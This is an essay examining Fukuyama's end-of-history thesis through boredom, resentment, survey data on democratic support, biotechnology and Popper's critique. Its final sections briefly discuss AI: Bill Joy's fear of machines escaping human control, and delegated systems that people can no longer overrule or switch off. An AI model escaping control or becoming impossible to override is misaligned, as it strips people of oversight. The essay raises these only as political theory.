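Fukuyama had not always drawn that lesson. He belonged to the neoconservatives, a group of intellectuals who wanted the United States to use its power to promote democracy, and he at first supported overthrowing Saddam, according to the introduction to *Francis Fukuyama and History's End*. By 2004 he had turned against the war's defenders, arguing in a dispute with the columnist Charles Krauthammer that they had exaggerated both the threat to America and America's ability to control the aftermath of an invasion. He still thought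 that Arab countries could become democracies, but "possibility is not likelihood". The following year he led a revolt at *The National Interest*, the journal that had made him famous, and helped found a new one, *The American Interest*, according to The Nation's *Getting to Denmark*.

In the 2006 afterword, Fukuyama denied ever meaning to justify American dominance. He said the European Union, which was trying to move beyond national sovereignty and military power, was a much fuller example of the end of history than the United States. He also wrote that outsiders can assist a country's political development but never carry it out themselves. By then, the war had also made his larger claim harder to defend. Chellaney (2009) argued in *International democratization push encounters strong headwinds* that the occupation and the abuses at Guantanamo Bay had made democratic values look like a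 tool of American foreign policy.

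## Would people stay content with a final order?

Liberal democracy could defeat every rival and still lose the loyalty of its own citizens. In the last paragraph of his 1989 essay, Fukuyama called the end of history "a very sad time", when nobody would need courage or idealism and people would spend their days on economic calculation and technical problems. He suggested that the prospect of "centuries of boredom" might start history again. Charles Powell told Margaret Thatcher in a memo that Fukuyama had added this "rather facetiously" and that it was not essential to the argument. Fukuyama evidently disagreed, since he gave the subject the last five chapters of his 1992 book, *The End of History and the Last Man*, and half of its title.

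### The last man

In those chapters, Fukuyama asked readers to suppose that liberal democracy no longer had any dangerous enemies abroad. He then asked whether the old democracies of Europe and America could last indefinitely, or would one day collapse from "some kind of internal rot", as communism had. He thought the answer depended on whether life in a liberal democracy satisfies human beings, and above all their thymos, or need for recognition. Looking around the world for challengers could not settle that. If liberal democracy does not satisfy people, he wrote, History will continue.

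Fukuyama largely agreed with critics on the left who say that liberal societies promise equal recognition but do not deliver it. A market economy needs a division of labour, and people will always respect surgeons more than dustmen, and dustmen more than the unemployed. He argued that poverty in a rich country harms people's dignity more than their bodies, so no level of prosperity can repair that harm. Like Tocqueville, he expected people to resent small inequalities more as the large ones disappeared. American cities, for example, had rebuilt their ordinary buses for wheelchair users to spare disabled people an insult, although a separate service would have cost less. Still, he thought liberal democracies could handle such demands by trading some liberty for more equality, as Scandinavia had.

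Fukuyama took the complaint from the right more seriously. The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) doubted that recognition was worth having if everybody got it. He imagined the "last man", who wants comfort, safety and good health, and would not risk any of them for a cause. In Fukuyama's version, education has made this person tolerant but hollow. He knows that people once killed each other over being Protestant or Catholic, concludes that their loyalties were silly prejudices, and stays at home. Fukuyama thought ambitious people would want more than this. A physicist cares more about the respect of a few great physicists than about praise in a magazine. Likewise, a right that belongs to everyone may do little for a person's pride.

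More equality eases the first complaint but worsens the second, so no liberal society can fully resolve both. This looks like a contradiction in Fukuyama's sense, and it threatens his thesis on its own terms.

The seriousness of the threat depends on which of Fukuyama's tests one uses. In 1989 he counted a problem as a contradiction only if some other system could solve it. Nietzsche's aristocracy would not solve it, since it would satisfy a few proud people by humiliating everyone else. Liberal democracy could therefore still rest on the best principle available. The 1992 test is harsher because it depends only on whether people are satisfied. Dissatisfied citizens might pull down the best system available with nothing better to replace it.

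### Outlets for ambition

Fukuyama hoped that liberal societies could find harmless outlets for people with megalothymia, the wish to be recognised as superior. The main outlet was business. In the 2025 interview *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Walker summarised Fukuyama's idea that entrepreneurs make the rest of society richer and that their work keeps them out of politics and the army. Elections let ambitious people compete for power, provided they give it up when they lose. Sport lets nations compete without killing, and mountaineering offers danger to people whose lives are otherwise safe.

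Kojève had found another outlet in Japan. In a note to his Hegel lectures, he had first predicted that people at the end of history would become animals again, well fed and contented but with nothing to fight for and nothing new to say in art or philosophy. By the late 1950s he thought the United States had already reached this condition. Then he visited Japan in 1959. In a later note, quoted in Language Log's *Snobbery*, he observed that the Japanese had lived for almost three centuries without civil or foreign war. Their nobles neither risked their lives nor worked, yet their existence was "anything but animal". They practised what he called snobbery, by which he meant difficult disciplines that served no practical purpose. *Introduction to Alexandre Kojève's "Moscow, August 1957"* (Jacobs, 2023) lists his examples, including Noh theatre, the tea ceremony and flower arranging. Kojève reasoned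 that no animal is a snob, and concluded that people could remain human after history ended.

Japan is a poor model for a society of equals, though. The nobles who practised these arts had hereditary rank, and peasants paid for their leisure. Flower arranging may have satisfied them because everyone already recognised them as superior. It also did not satisfy all of them. Samurai of modest rank led the revolt that overthrew the old order in 1868, after American warships had exposed its weakness.

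Business has also proved a less safe outlet for ambition than Fukuyama hoped. In 1992 he cited Donald Trump, then a property developer, as an example of the arrogant display that freedom permits. He told Walker in 2025 that megalothymia had driven Trump and Elon Musk into politics, with terrible consequences. As well as absorbing a person's ambition, business can supply the money and fame he needs to pursue it elsewhere.

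### Struggling for the sake of it

Towards the end of the 1992 book, in a passage quoted in Quillette's *Last Man Standing*, Fukuyama predicted that if people cannot fight for a just cause because an earlier generation has already won it, "then they will struggle against the just cause". He thought they would do so partly from boredom. His examples were the students who rebelled in Paris in 1968, who lived in one of the freest and richest societies in history, and the crowds that cheered the outbreak of war in 1914 after a long European peace.

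Later research has weakened Fukuyama's 1914 example. In *The Spirit of 1914* (2000), the historian Jeffrey Verhey found from German newspapers of the time that enthusiasm for war came largely from students and the urban middle class, while many workers and farmers were frightened. This still gives Fukuyama some support, since the enthusiasts were the more comfortable people, but it does not show that a whole nation wanted to escape peace.

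Psychologists have tested on a small scale whether boredom makes people's political views more extreme. For *Going to Political Extremes in Response to Boredom* (2016), Wijnand van Tilburg and Eric Igou gave 97 people in Ireland either a longer or a shorter version of a dull copying task. Those who did more copying then described their political views as more extreme. In a separate survey of 859 people, those who said they bored easily also held more extreme views. Boredom can apparently shift the political views people report slightly, but these studies did not test whether it can bring down a government.

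It is also too easy to attribute a protest to boredom after the event. Fukuyama suggested to Walker that American students camped out for the Palestinians because they wanted others to see them struggling for justice. Perhaps some did, but the same could be said of the students who went to Mississippi in 1964 to register Black voters, and those students had a just cause that had not yet been won. To separate boredom from conviction, a researcher would have to show that people protest more when they are comfortable, whatever the merits of the cause.

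Quillette's *Chaos at the End of History* reports a different objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said in an interview that ennui in a rich and peaceful democracy should not rank high among our problems. "We should all have such ennui," he said. He is right that boredom is better than tyranny, but Fukuyama worried that bored people might bring tyranny back.

### From boredom to resentment

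In *Identity* (2018), Fukuyama put more weight on perceived insults to a group, which could be a nation, a religion, a race or a social class. He argued that people will follow a leader who tells them their group has been insulted. Vladimir Putin spoke of the West's contempt for Russia after 1991, and Trump appealed to white workers who believed that educated city dwellers looked down on them. Money mattered too, but Fukuyama thought people often experienced a loss of income as a loss of standing. He also criticised parts of the left for dividing citizens into ever smaller groups, each with its own grievance. His remedy was a national identity based on shared political beliefs, which immigrants could adopt, and he proposed a period of national service to strengthen it.

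Boredom and resentment are both forms of frustrated thymos, the desire for recognition, but they have opposite implications for Fukuyama's thesis. Resentful citizens think they have not received equal recognition, so liberal democracy may only need to provide it more fully to satisfy them. Bored citizens have received it and find that it is not enough, so liberal democracy would fail to satisfy them even if it worked as intended.

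Fukuyama made a related distinction when he talked to Mounk in 2026. Extrinsic problems, such as a pandemic or an invasion, come from outside and might be handled badly by any government, while intrinsic problems come from the idea of liberalism itself. He called powerful internal contradictions "the real counterargument" to what he had written in 1989 and 1991, and said it was now much more plausible. He also saw some truth in the view that liberalism depends on habits it did not create. For example, Protestant churches had taught Americans to respect individual choice and form associations, but were now declining or turning authoritarian.

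Resentment over lost jobs or closed factories looks mostly extrinsic, because better policies could in principle reduce it, while boredom looks intrinsic. Fukuyama has attributed the same populist movements to both without saying how much each contributes, so it is hard to tell whether he thinks those movements refute his thesis.

### A cycle instead of an end

In September 2026 Fukuyama offered a third explanation, a "generational cycle", when he spoke to Prospect about his memoir. He thought that living in an illiberal society was one of the most powerful reasons for believing in liberalism. Young Poles have never lived under a dictatorship, he said, so they can begin to imagine that the European Union is one. The end of history might therefore be "a sort of cyclical thing", in which people try illiberal government, learn how bad it is, and return to liberal democracy. Fukuyama was more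 or less agreeing with Brad DeLong, who had complained in 2022 that he was starting to sound like the old theorists of political cycles.

Some of his thesis survives this change. If people return to liberal democracy every time they try something else, that is good evidence that it rests on the best principle. Societies could also still tend towards it, as a pendulum does towards its resting point. A country that repeatedly spent sixty years as a liberal democracy and then fifteen under an illiberal government would be a liberal democracy 80 per cent of the time.

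But the cycle can continue only if people can see that the illiberal government has failed and can still remove it. Suppose, for illustration, that in each cycle there is a 10 per cent chance that they cannot, because the government has learned how to stay in power for good. The chance of returning to liberal government every time over seven cycles is then 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. In the long run, such a country would almost certainly end up with a permanent illiberal order. A smaller chance would only delay this, as long as it did not shrink towards zero.

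### Do people forget why they wanted democracy?

Poland, Fukuyama's own example, supports his argument less than he suggests. The nationalist Law and Justice party lost power in the 2023 election, but according to exit polls it won about half the vote among people over sixty and only about 15 per cent among those under thirty. The party's strongest supporters were the voters who remembered communism best. However, about a third of voters under thirty chose a far-right candidate in the first round of the 2025 presidential election, so the young are not reliably liberal either.

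The survey evidence began to attract wide attention when Roberto Foa and Yascha Mounk published *The Danger of Deconsolidation* (2016). They used the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries to rate how essential it is to live in a democracy, on a scale from 1 to 10. More than two-thirds of Americans born before the Second World War chose 10, but less than a third of those born since 1980 did. The share of young Americans who thought democracy was a bad way to run their country also rose, from 16 per cent in 1995 to 24 per cent in 2011. Among young Europeans, it rose from 8 to 13 per cent.

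The political scientist Erik Voeten objected that counting only the 10s treats an answer of 9 as if it were a rejection of democracy. The gap between generations was much smaller when he compared average scores. Amy Alexander and Christian Welzel argued in *The Myth of Deconsolidation* (2017) that young people had long been less attached to politics than their elders and tended to become more attached as they aged. They also thought that younger people had a more liberal idea of democracy and so might judge their governments more harshly. The increases between 1995 and 2011 were among people of the same age, which partly answers the point about age, but they involve minorities of a quarter or less.

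Even if Foa and Mounk were right about the United States, their finding would not show that young Americans had forgotten dictatorship, because their grandparents had never lived under one either. Older Americans had watched their country fight Hitler, which may have taught them something similar to what living under a dictatorship teaches, but that is a looser idea than Fukuyama's.

Christopher Claassen's *In the Mood for Democracy?* (2020) tested a broader claim, one that political scientists generally believed: that people come to value democracy by living with it. Claassen combined many surveys into yearly estimates of public support for democracy in 135 countries, over periods of up to thirty years, and checked how support moved when V-Dem's democracy scores rose or fell. Support tended to fall after a country became more democratic and to rise after it became less so. The reaction was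 mostly against courts and other limits on the majority, not elections.

This would fit Fukuyama's cycle well, although the thermostat effect can occur without one generation replacing another. But the finding is fragile, because Claassen's yearly figures are estimates that rest on very few surveys in some countries. In *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty*, Yuehong Cassandra Tai, Yue Hu and Frederick Solt (2024) repeated the analysis with the margins of error included, and the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. Adding more surveys did not change this. The same happened to Claassen's companion finding that public support helps democracies survive.

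The study that bears most directly on Fukuyama's claim is evidence against it. In *Communism's Shadow* (2017), Grigore Pop-Eleches and Joshua Tucker compared people in formerly communist countries with people elsewhere, and those who had lived under communism for longer with those who had lived under it for less time. On average, people who had lived under communism longer supported democracy less. Communist schools and workplaces had apparently taught people to distrust democracy, and decades of bad government did not undo that distrust. The surveys mostly date from the twenty-five years after 1989, so they cannot show what these people's grandchildren will think, but they do show that living under a dictatorship does not reliably turn people into liberals.

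More recent surveys do find unhappy young people. For *Can Democracy Deliver?* (2023), the Open Society Foundations polled more than 36,000 people in thirty countries. Among those aged 18 to 35, 57 per cent thought democracy preferable to any other form of government, compared with 71 per cent of those over 56. Army rule seemed a good way to run a country to 42 per cent of the younger group and 20 per cent of the older. A single poll cannot show whether such differences come from people's age or from when they were born. *Youth and Satisfaction with Democracy* (Foa et al., 2020) could separate the two because it drew on nearly five million responses collected since 1973. By their mid-thirties, 55 per cent of people born between 1981 and 1996 were dissatisfied with democracy, compared with less than half of the previous generation at the same age. But people who are dissatisfied with democracy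 do not necessarily reject it. In a 2023 poll, only one American in ten said their democracy was working well, and many of the others presumably wanted it to work better.

### Wages, migration and phones

Foa and his colleagues blamed the discontent mainly on economic problems, particularly youth unemployment and the cost of housing. Long-run evidence suggests that some economic shocks help the far right. In *Going to Extremes* (2016), Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in twenty rich countries since 1870. They found that far-right parties increased their vote by about 30 per cent on average after a financial crisis, so that a party with 10 per cent would rise to 13. They found no such effect after ordinary recessions.

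When Prospect asked Fukuyama what had changed his mind, he said that material conditions had never been better, and did not name stagnant wages. Conditions are better than in most of human history, but few voters compare themselves with people in the distant past. *The Fading American Dream* (Chetty et al., 2017) found that about 90 per cent of Americans born in 1940 earned more than their parents had at the same age, but only about half of those born in the 1980s did. Fukuyama should have expected this to matter, because under his own theory of thymos, people judge their worth by comparison with others.

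Migration also affects how people vote. Between 1986 and 1998, Denmark distributed refugees among its municipalities in a way that depended little on local politics. In *Refugee Migration and Electoral Outcomes* (2019), Christian Dustmann, Kristine Vasiljeva and Anna Piil Damm found that a larger share of refugees led to more votes for anti-immigration parties in most places, but fewer in the biggest cities.

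*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev and two colleagues, 2021) compares the spread of fast mobile connections with Gallup polls of about 840,000 people in 116 countries. Approval of the government fell where coverage arrived, unless the government censored the internet. In Europe, populist parties gained votes. Some of this discontent may be healthy, because people were partly learning about real corruption.

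These explanations fit the timing better than boredom does. Western Europeans were already comfortable and at peace in 1975, yet the populist surge came decades later, after a financial crisis, a large rise in immigration and the arrival of smartphones. The most comfortable people were also not its main supporters. But money cannot be the whole explanation. Poland was the only member of the European Union to avoid a recession in 2009, and it elected Law and Justice six years later. Fukuyama's account of resentment fits such cases quite well, and it can also explain the others, since a closed factory or a new neighbour can feel like a loss of standing. Boredom adds much less to the explanation, except perhaps for the leaders.

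### If nobody had to work

A much richer society would test this more severely. Walker asked Fukuyama to imagine that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work, had made human labour unnecessary and that everybody lived on a basic income from the state. Fukuyama answered that people would never accept it. He said that they take pride in being useful and that a wage is evidence that they are. The income would do nothing for the self-respect of people who felt that "you're just paying me for existing".

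An experiment supports him about work. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam et al., 2022) studied 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. Some received a simple job, some received the same money without a job, and the rest received neither. Work improved mental well-being far more than money alone did, and 66 per cent of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a time without pay.

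His claim that people would refuse the money is weaker. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 45 per cent of Americans favoured a basic income of $1,000 a month, including two-thirds of adults under thirty. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) describes a trial that paid 1,000 low-income Americans the same amount for three years. The recipients accepted the money and worked only an hour or two less each week. People seem happy to receive unearned income as long as they can also have a job, but nobody has tested what happens when no jobs are available.

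Fukuyama does not expect this question to be tested. He told Walker that human desires have no limit, and that billionaires still get up in the morning to do things. But endless desire guarantees only that there will always be more to produce. If machines can produce it more cheaply, people will not be needed to make it.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further than Fukuyama by imagining a "solved world", in which technology is fully developed, governments are good, and no practical problem requires human effort. Bostrom thinks people could adapt to losing paid work by learning to live like the leisured classes of the past. He sees a deeper problem in that much of what they do with their leisure would become pointless too. There would be no need to exercise if a drug kept everyone fit, or to study if a machine could put knowledge straight into the brain. Even parents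 might find that a machine looked after their children better than they could.

He answers that people could still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities they enjoy for their own sake, and could create purposes artificially. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so a robot that carries it there is no help. People can also give each other reasons to act. If a friend wants a song that you wrote yourself, no machine can supply it. Some older purposes would also survive, such as keeping a promise or honouring the dead.

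Chess suggests that games can satisfy the desire for recognition to some extent. Computers have beaten the best players since 1997, yet the game is more popular than ever. Recognition may even become more important in a solved world, because machines cannot create more first places. But that would help the winners much more than everybody else, and people who lose at chess today can usually still get recognition from a job or a family that depends on them. Walker raised a similar doubt about the landed gentry, who could enjoy their leisure because society already looked up to them. Fukuyama sees video games as an outlet that already exists, but he worries that players never suffer the consequences of the risks they take. Like Hegel, he thinks people feel most fully human when they risk their lives, which games like golf do not require.

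Bostrom also considers a more direct remedy, in which people use advanced enough technology to alter their brains so that they never feel bored. That would remove the danger Fukuyama described in 1989, but people might then be content with any order, so their contentment would no longer be evidence that the order was good.

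## Can a political order be final while science keeps advancing?

A drug that abolished boredom would remove one threat to liberal democracy, but it would also alter human nature, which Fukuyama's argument treats as fixed. He raised this problem himself in 1999 and has kept returning to it since.

Fukuyama wrote a retrospective, "Second Thoughts", for *The National Interest* on the tenth anniversary of his essay. In a shorter version for *The Independent*, he wrote that nothing since 1989 had shaken his view that liberal democracy and a market economy were the only viable choices for modern societies. But he also called his argument that history culminates in the liberal state "fundamentally flawed". He said that only one of the hundreds of people who had commented on it had found its true weakness, which was that history cannot end "as long as modern natural science has no end".

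These statements are compatible, because liberal democracy could have no rival in 1999 and a discovery in 2050 could still produce one. But the concession undermines much of what he had added in 1992, when he made science one of the two forces that push societies towards democracy. Scientific knowledge keeps accumulating after a country becomes a liberal democracy, and he had given no reason why it should then stop changing politics.

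Fukuyama has changed his mind more than once about how serious this problem is. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), a book on biotechnology that grew out of the retrospective, he called it the only criticism he had found impossible to refute. The 2006 afterword to his earlier book, which openDemocracy published, lists the unintended effects of technology as the last of four serious challenges, after Islam, the lack of democracy between states and the weakness of governments in poor countries. In 2025 he told Walker that there could be no end of history "unless you have an end of technological development".

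Technology could have this effect by changing human beings so that liberal democracy no longer satisfied them. It could also do so without changing them, by altering what governments and their opponents can do.

### Better tools for old utopias

In a talk about the book in May 2002, Fukuyama blamed the failure of communism on human nature. Marx had expected people to care about all humanity, but they care mostly about their relatives and a small circle of friends. Governments that abolished private property and subordinated the family to the state were therefore "pounding a square peg of human nature into a round hole". Their tools, such as labour camps, were too crude to change human nature.

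Drugs and gene editing might change human nature in ways that labour camps could not. This possibility weakens Fukuyama's argument by elimination as well as his argument from recognition. If communism failed because it did not suit human beings, its failure is little evidence that it would also fail among beings designed to suit it.

Fukuyama thought this could start without a dictator. His example was Ritalin, which doctors prescribe to children who find it hard to sit still and concentrate. Some children cannot function without it, but he thought busy parents and overburdened schools also gave it to children who mainly needed more interesting lessons. He said it was about as close to an agent of social control as he could imagine, although everyone involved meant well. For the same reason, he found Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) more challenging than George Orwell's *Nineteen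 Eighty-Four* (1949). Orwell's rulers torture people into obedience, while Huxley's breed and drug them to enjoy their place, so hardly anyone has a reason to rebel.

A political order would last longer if people were more compliant, and it might also last longer if they lived longer. Fukuyama thinks that most people form their outlook by about age thirty and rarely change it afterwards, so politics changes largely because one generation replaces another. If people routinely lived to 150, generations would replace each other much more slowly. He mentioned Fidel Castro and Francisco Franco to Walker as leaders who had already outlived their political time. Advancing science could therefore delay political change as well as restart History, and the order it preserved could be a bad one.

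### Factor X

Fukuyama thought the most immediate danger was that rich parents would buy better genes for their children. Thomas Jefferson wrote that most people had not been born with saddles on their backs, nor a favoured few born booted and spurred to ride them. Fukuyama read this as a factual claim, which genetic engineering could make false, and he believed that equal rights depend on it.

Fukuyama introduced the term "Factor X" for the essential human quality he thinks people share once we set aside everything accidental about them, such as looks, class, sex, race and talents. In his view, this quality deserves a minimum of respect. Anyone who has it has human rights, and any adult who has it also has political rights.

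Factor X is hard to identify. Christians can answer that God made human beings in his image. Immanuel Kant's answer was the capacity for moral choice, but this requires a free will outside natural causes, which most scientists do not believe in. Darwin's theory adds another difficulty because it treats a species as a changing population with no permanent essence. The philosopher of biology David Hull concluded that rights should not depend on human nature, and said he failed to see why people must be essentially the same to have them. Fukuyama replied that people can have rights without being the same, but must be the same in some critical respect to have *equal* rights.

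Fukuyama answered that Factor X is the whole formed by reason, language, moral choice, sociability, consciousness and emotion, and that no one of them is enough. He put particular weight on emotion, using a thought experiment from the political theorist Robert McShea in which a person meets two creatures on a desert island, both able to reason and talk. One looks like a lion but has human emotions, and the other looks human but has a lion's emotions. Most of us would rather make friends with the first.

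Fukuyama wanted a sharp boundary, but a bundle of traits does not give one. When Walker asked whether Neanderthals would have had rights, Fukuyama admitted that this "poses a real problem". He would protect them from cruelty because they could suffer. But if their minds never developed beyond those of seven-year-old children, he thought there was a strong case for denying them the vote. On this view, different parts of the bundle support different rights. Someone could then argue that people with more of the bundle deserve more rights, which is the conclusion Factor X was supposed to block.

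John Rawls had offered an answer in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He compared the basis of equality to being inside a circle, where some points are closer to the centre but all are equally inside. In the same way, everyone with a certain minimum capacity for moral judgement is owed equal justice, however far others exceed the minimum. Democracies already give a genius only one vote, and by the same principle genetically improved people would get one vote each.

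The improved class might refuse to accept that. Fukuyama worried that children whose parents had selected their genes would regard their success as deserved and lose their sympathy for the unlucky. But aristocrats looked down on commoners for centuries without having better genes, so genetic equality never guaranteed equal rights. It made equality easier to defend, though, because reformers could show that the supposed differences between races, or between men and women, came from prejudice or from conditions that could change.

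Nick Bostrom answered Fukuyama and other opponents of enhancement in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He argued that modified people could have dignity too, and that societies could give them rights without taking any from unmodified people. If he is right, liberal democracies could extend their existing principle of equal rights to new kinds of people, as they have to women and former slaves. Fukuyama doubted that citizens would meekly accept a genetic aristocracy. He thought it was one of the few issues over which people in rich democracies might take up arms, and that governments might pay to improve the genes of the poor.

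### Would people choose to change themselves?

*The National Interest* printed six responses to the retrospective, by Mansfield and colleagues. The biologist E. O. Wilson came closest to saying that Fukuyama had no need to recant, concluding that "Professor Fukuyama got it right the first time." Wilson defined human nature as a large set of inherited biases in how people perceive, learn and form attachments. For example, two people who live closely together during the first thirty months of either one's life usually feel no sexual attraction to each other later, and other primates show the same effect. Many genes influence each trait and most genes influence several, so a change meant to improve one trait will often damage another. Wilson expected that by the time scientists understood all this, moral objections would have limited them to curing disease and making minor enhancements.

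Wilson has been right about the difficulty so far. Only three children with edited genomes are publicly known, all born in China. Choosing among embryos is much easier than editing them, but Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) that picking the embryo with the highest genetic score would raise IQ by only about 2.5 points on average.

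His prediction about morals is less convincing. He wrote that human beings would never choose to become posthuman, but parents would make such choices individually, each for an obvious benefit to a child. Gertrude Himmelfarb, who had criticised the rest of Fukuyama's theory, thought he was right about this, because the immediate benefits could outweigh any thought of where the technology was leading.

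Fukuyama had suggested that Ritalin and Prozac were an early sign of a new type of human being, but Mansfield thought they would only help to produce the last man. He argued that Ritalin calms high-spirited boys and Prozac cheers up low-spirited women, leaving everyone equally placid. In that case biotechnology would complete the end of history rather than restart history. Mansfield's view seems to better describe the drugs people actually take, which mostly bring them closer to the average. It may not hold for technologies that make some people far more capable than others.

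The columnist Robert Samuelson asked why Fukuyama had singled out science. He accepted that its future was indeterminate but said that "a lot of other things are equally indeterminate". The ageing of rich countries, for instance, might force their governments into unpopular cuts. Fukuyama could answer that science has a special place in his theory as a cause of other changes. But the objection has some force, because a theory that one kind of surprise can overturn is probably open to others. Joseph Nye similarly guessed that something unexpected would happen long before biotechnology changed human nature.

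### The internet and shared facts

Fukuyama told Walker that in the 1990s he led a study group in Washington on the political effects of information technology and biotechnology, and judged biotechnology the more important. He still thinks that may be true in the long run, but the internet has disrupted politics far more than he imagined.

Technology can change the distribution of power without changing human nature. In the nineteenth century, mass production required very large organisations, and Fukuyama thinks this strengthened centralised government. People expected the internet to have the opposite effect by spreading information and therefore power. In his 1999 article he called the new media "profoundly democratising" and said that no country could ever truly cut itself off from them. In *Our Posthuman Future* he wrote that Orwell had foreseen the telescreen but misjudged its political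 effect, since networked computers could do much the same things but citizens were using them to watch the government.

By 2025 Fukuyama thought the internet had been "all too successful" at spreading information. In his view it had destroyed the authority of once-trusted sources of facts, and he found it hard to imagine how democracy could work among citizens who did not agree on what had happened. Meanwhile, China censors its internet and uses it to watch its citizens, so Orwell's political predictions now look less mistaken than they did in 2002.

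Nye made the same mistake in 1999. He expected governments wanting high levels of development would have to give up many of their controls on information, because investors demand openness and skilled people dislike censorship. China has become much richer since then while tightening its controls. Both men understood how the internet worked but failed to foresee the uses that companies and governments would later invent for it, such as feeds that rank posts by how much attention they attract.

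### What Popper's argument rules out

In his 1999 response, Robin Fox said that Fukuyama had stumbled on a special case of a general argument by Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science. Popper used the word "historicism" for the belief that social science can discover where history is going. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued against it in these steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
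2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper reasoned that if we knew today what we will discover only tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with someone in the Stone Age who predicts that another person will invent the wheel. To make the prediction, he has to explain what a wheel is, and in doing so he invents it himself.

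This shows that we cannot predict the *content* of new ideas, but we can sometimes predict other things about them. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore forecast that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. He was roughly right for decades, with one adjustment to the interval, although he could not have known how engineers would do it. The conclusion is also a little too broad, because some parts of history depend less on new knowledge than others, and we may be able to predict those.

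Popper accepted some social predictions, including conditional ones, which state what will happen if certain conditions hold. He also accepted claims about what cannot be done, and compared them to the laws of physics. Without knowing anything else about future inventions, we can be confident that no one will build a perpetual motion machine. His social example was that a government cannot introduce tariffs on farm products and at the same time reduce the cost of living.

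Fukuyama's claim that societies tend towards liberal democracy is hard to defend if he means it as an unconditional forecast. Popper distinguished laws from trends, which continue only as long as the conditions behind them do. The spread of democracy after 1975 was a trend, and new technology can alter its conditions. Fukuyama could make a weaker, conditional claim, such as that industrial societies with educated middle classes tend to become democratic. That claim is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to a society that is no longer industrial or in which educated people have lost their bargaining power.

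Fukuyama's argument from recognition holds up better against Popper's because equal recognition cannot spread any further once everyone has it. But this limit holds only while "everyone" means the same beings as before and they still want equal recognition, and biotechnology could change both. Popper's argument that we cannot foresee what science will make possible therefore works best together with Fukuyama's, which shows how much the theory depends on those possibilities.

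Neither argument proves that a better principle than liberal democracy exists. But to rule one out, a philosopher would need something like the theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It proves that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, so no future computer will find an exception. Political philosophers have no comparable theorem about principles of government.

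### Does new technology require a new principle?

Fukuyama went from saying that liberal democracy might not outlast the advance of science to saying that it cannot when he told Walker that without "technological stasis" there could be no stasis in political forms. His own account of history counts against the stronger claim. If Kojève was right that the principles of liberty and equality triumphed in 1806, they have lasted through two centuries of technological change.

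The forms of government changed enormously over that period. Countries introduced the secret ballot, mass political parties, public schools and old-age pensions, many of them in response to problems that industry had created. Fukuyama never denied that these forms would keep changing. His thesis was about the principle behind them, which can stay the same while people find new ways to apply it. In 2021, for example, he and two co-authors proposed in *How to Save Democracy from Technology* that users should be able to choose independent companies to filter what they see on large platforms. This would be a new way to serve the old purpose of stopping anyone from controlling public debate.

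This record is weak evidence, however. The economist Carlota Perez counts four technological revolutions since 1800, based on steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and mass production, and computers. If each had a 50 per cent chance of destroying liberal democracy, it would still have survived all four about 6 per cent of the time, so its survival isn't enough to reject those odds by the usual 5 per cent standard. Liberal democracy also did not survive everywhere. Mussolini and Hitler destroyed it in two industrial countries and used radio and cinema to strengthen their hold.

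More importantly, none of the four revolutions changed human nature or created anything besides humans that could govern. The record is therefore some evidence that liberal democracy can cope with new machines and media, but it is no evidence of what would happen if a technology did either of those things.

### When is it still the same order?

Adaptation can be defined too broadly. If every change counts as a new application of the old principle, no technological advance could refute the thesis, however different society becomes.

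A political order can change its basic principle while keeping its names and ceremonies, so these are a poor guide to whether it has lasted. After 27 BC the emperor Augustus kept the Roman Senate, the consuls and the annual elections, and claimed to have restored the republic, but he controlled the army and usually got the candidates he wanted. Britain still has a monarch and a House of Lords, as it did in 1800, but it has since become a democracy in which the monarch no longer chooses the government and almost every adult citizen can vote.

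A better test is whether a society still meets the definition of liberal democracy after a change. The law must still protect everyone's rights, and voters must still be able to remove the people in charge and reverse what they did. Old-age pensions easily meet this test, but a law giving genetically improved citizens two votes would fail it, even if a majority had adopted it fairly.

It is harder to judge whether a political order stays the same when it delegates decisions to machines. Many democracies let an independent central bank set interest rates, and voters cannot dismiss its governor. Most people would still call these countries democracies, because the legislature created the bank and can change its powers. By the same reasoning, a country could remain a democracy if its parliament let a machine set interest rates. The political order would change if nobody could overrule the machine,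 or if people depended on it so heavily that they could not in practice use their legal right to switch it off. The second case would be hard to spot, because no law would have changed.

### What Fukuyama has said about AI

*Our Posthuman Future* (2002) mentions the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning that tiny self-replicating machines might escape human control and destroy their creators. Fukuyama considered such threats "the easiest to deal with because they are so obvious". He reasoned that people who expect a machine to kill them will protect themselves, and that people had so far had a reasonable record of keeping machines under control.

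Even then, Fukuyama suspected that machine intelligence would come very close to human intelligence, but he doubted that computers would ever have emotions. A robot with heat sensors could pull its hand out of a fire without feeling pain, so nobody could infer feelings from its behaviour. He repeated this to Walker in 2025 and said he had no idea how anyone could tell whether a machine had an inner life. Walker pointed out that this might not matter politically, because an AI that convinced enough people it was conscious could win rights anyway. Fukuyama conceded only that it might. Yet the question bears on his thesis, because recognition is complete only if people agree on who should receive it.

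By 2025 Fukuyama thought that general-purpose AI was "really, really big", and that institutions would adapt to it even more slowly than they had to earlier technologies. He would not predict where AI would lead, and compared the question to asking Thomas Edison to foresee every use of electricity over the next hundred years.

Fukuyama did see a danger in delegation. People already let computers gather and process information. The "big issue", he told Walker, was whether they would also give machines the power to make life-and-death decisions, and he suspected they would. He put this more strongly in a podcast episode, *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, which treats AI as an existential threat to humanity and includes the line "We are going to delegate too much authority to machines".

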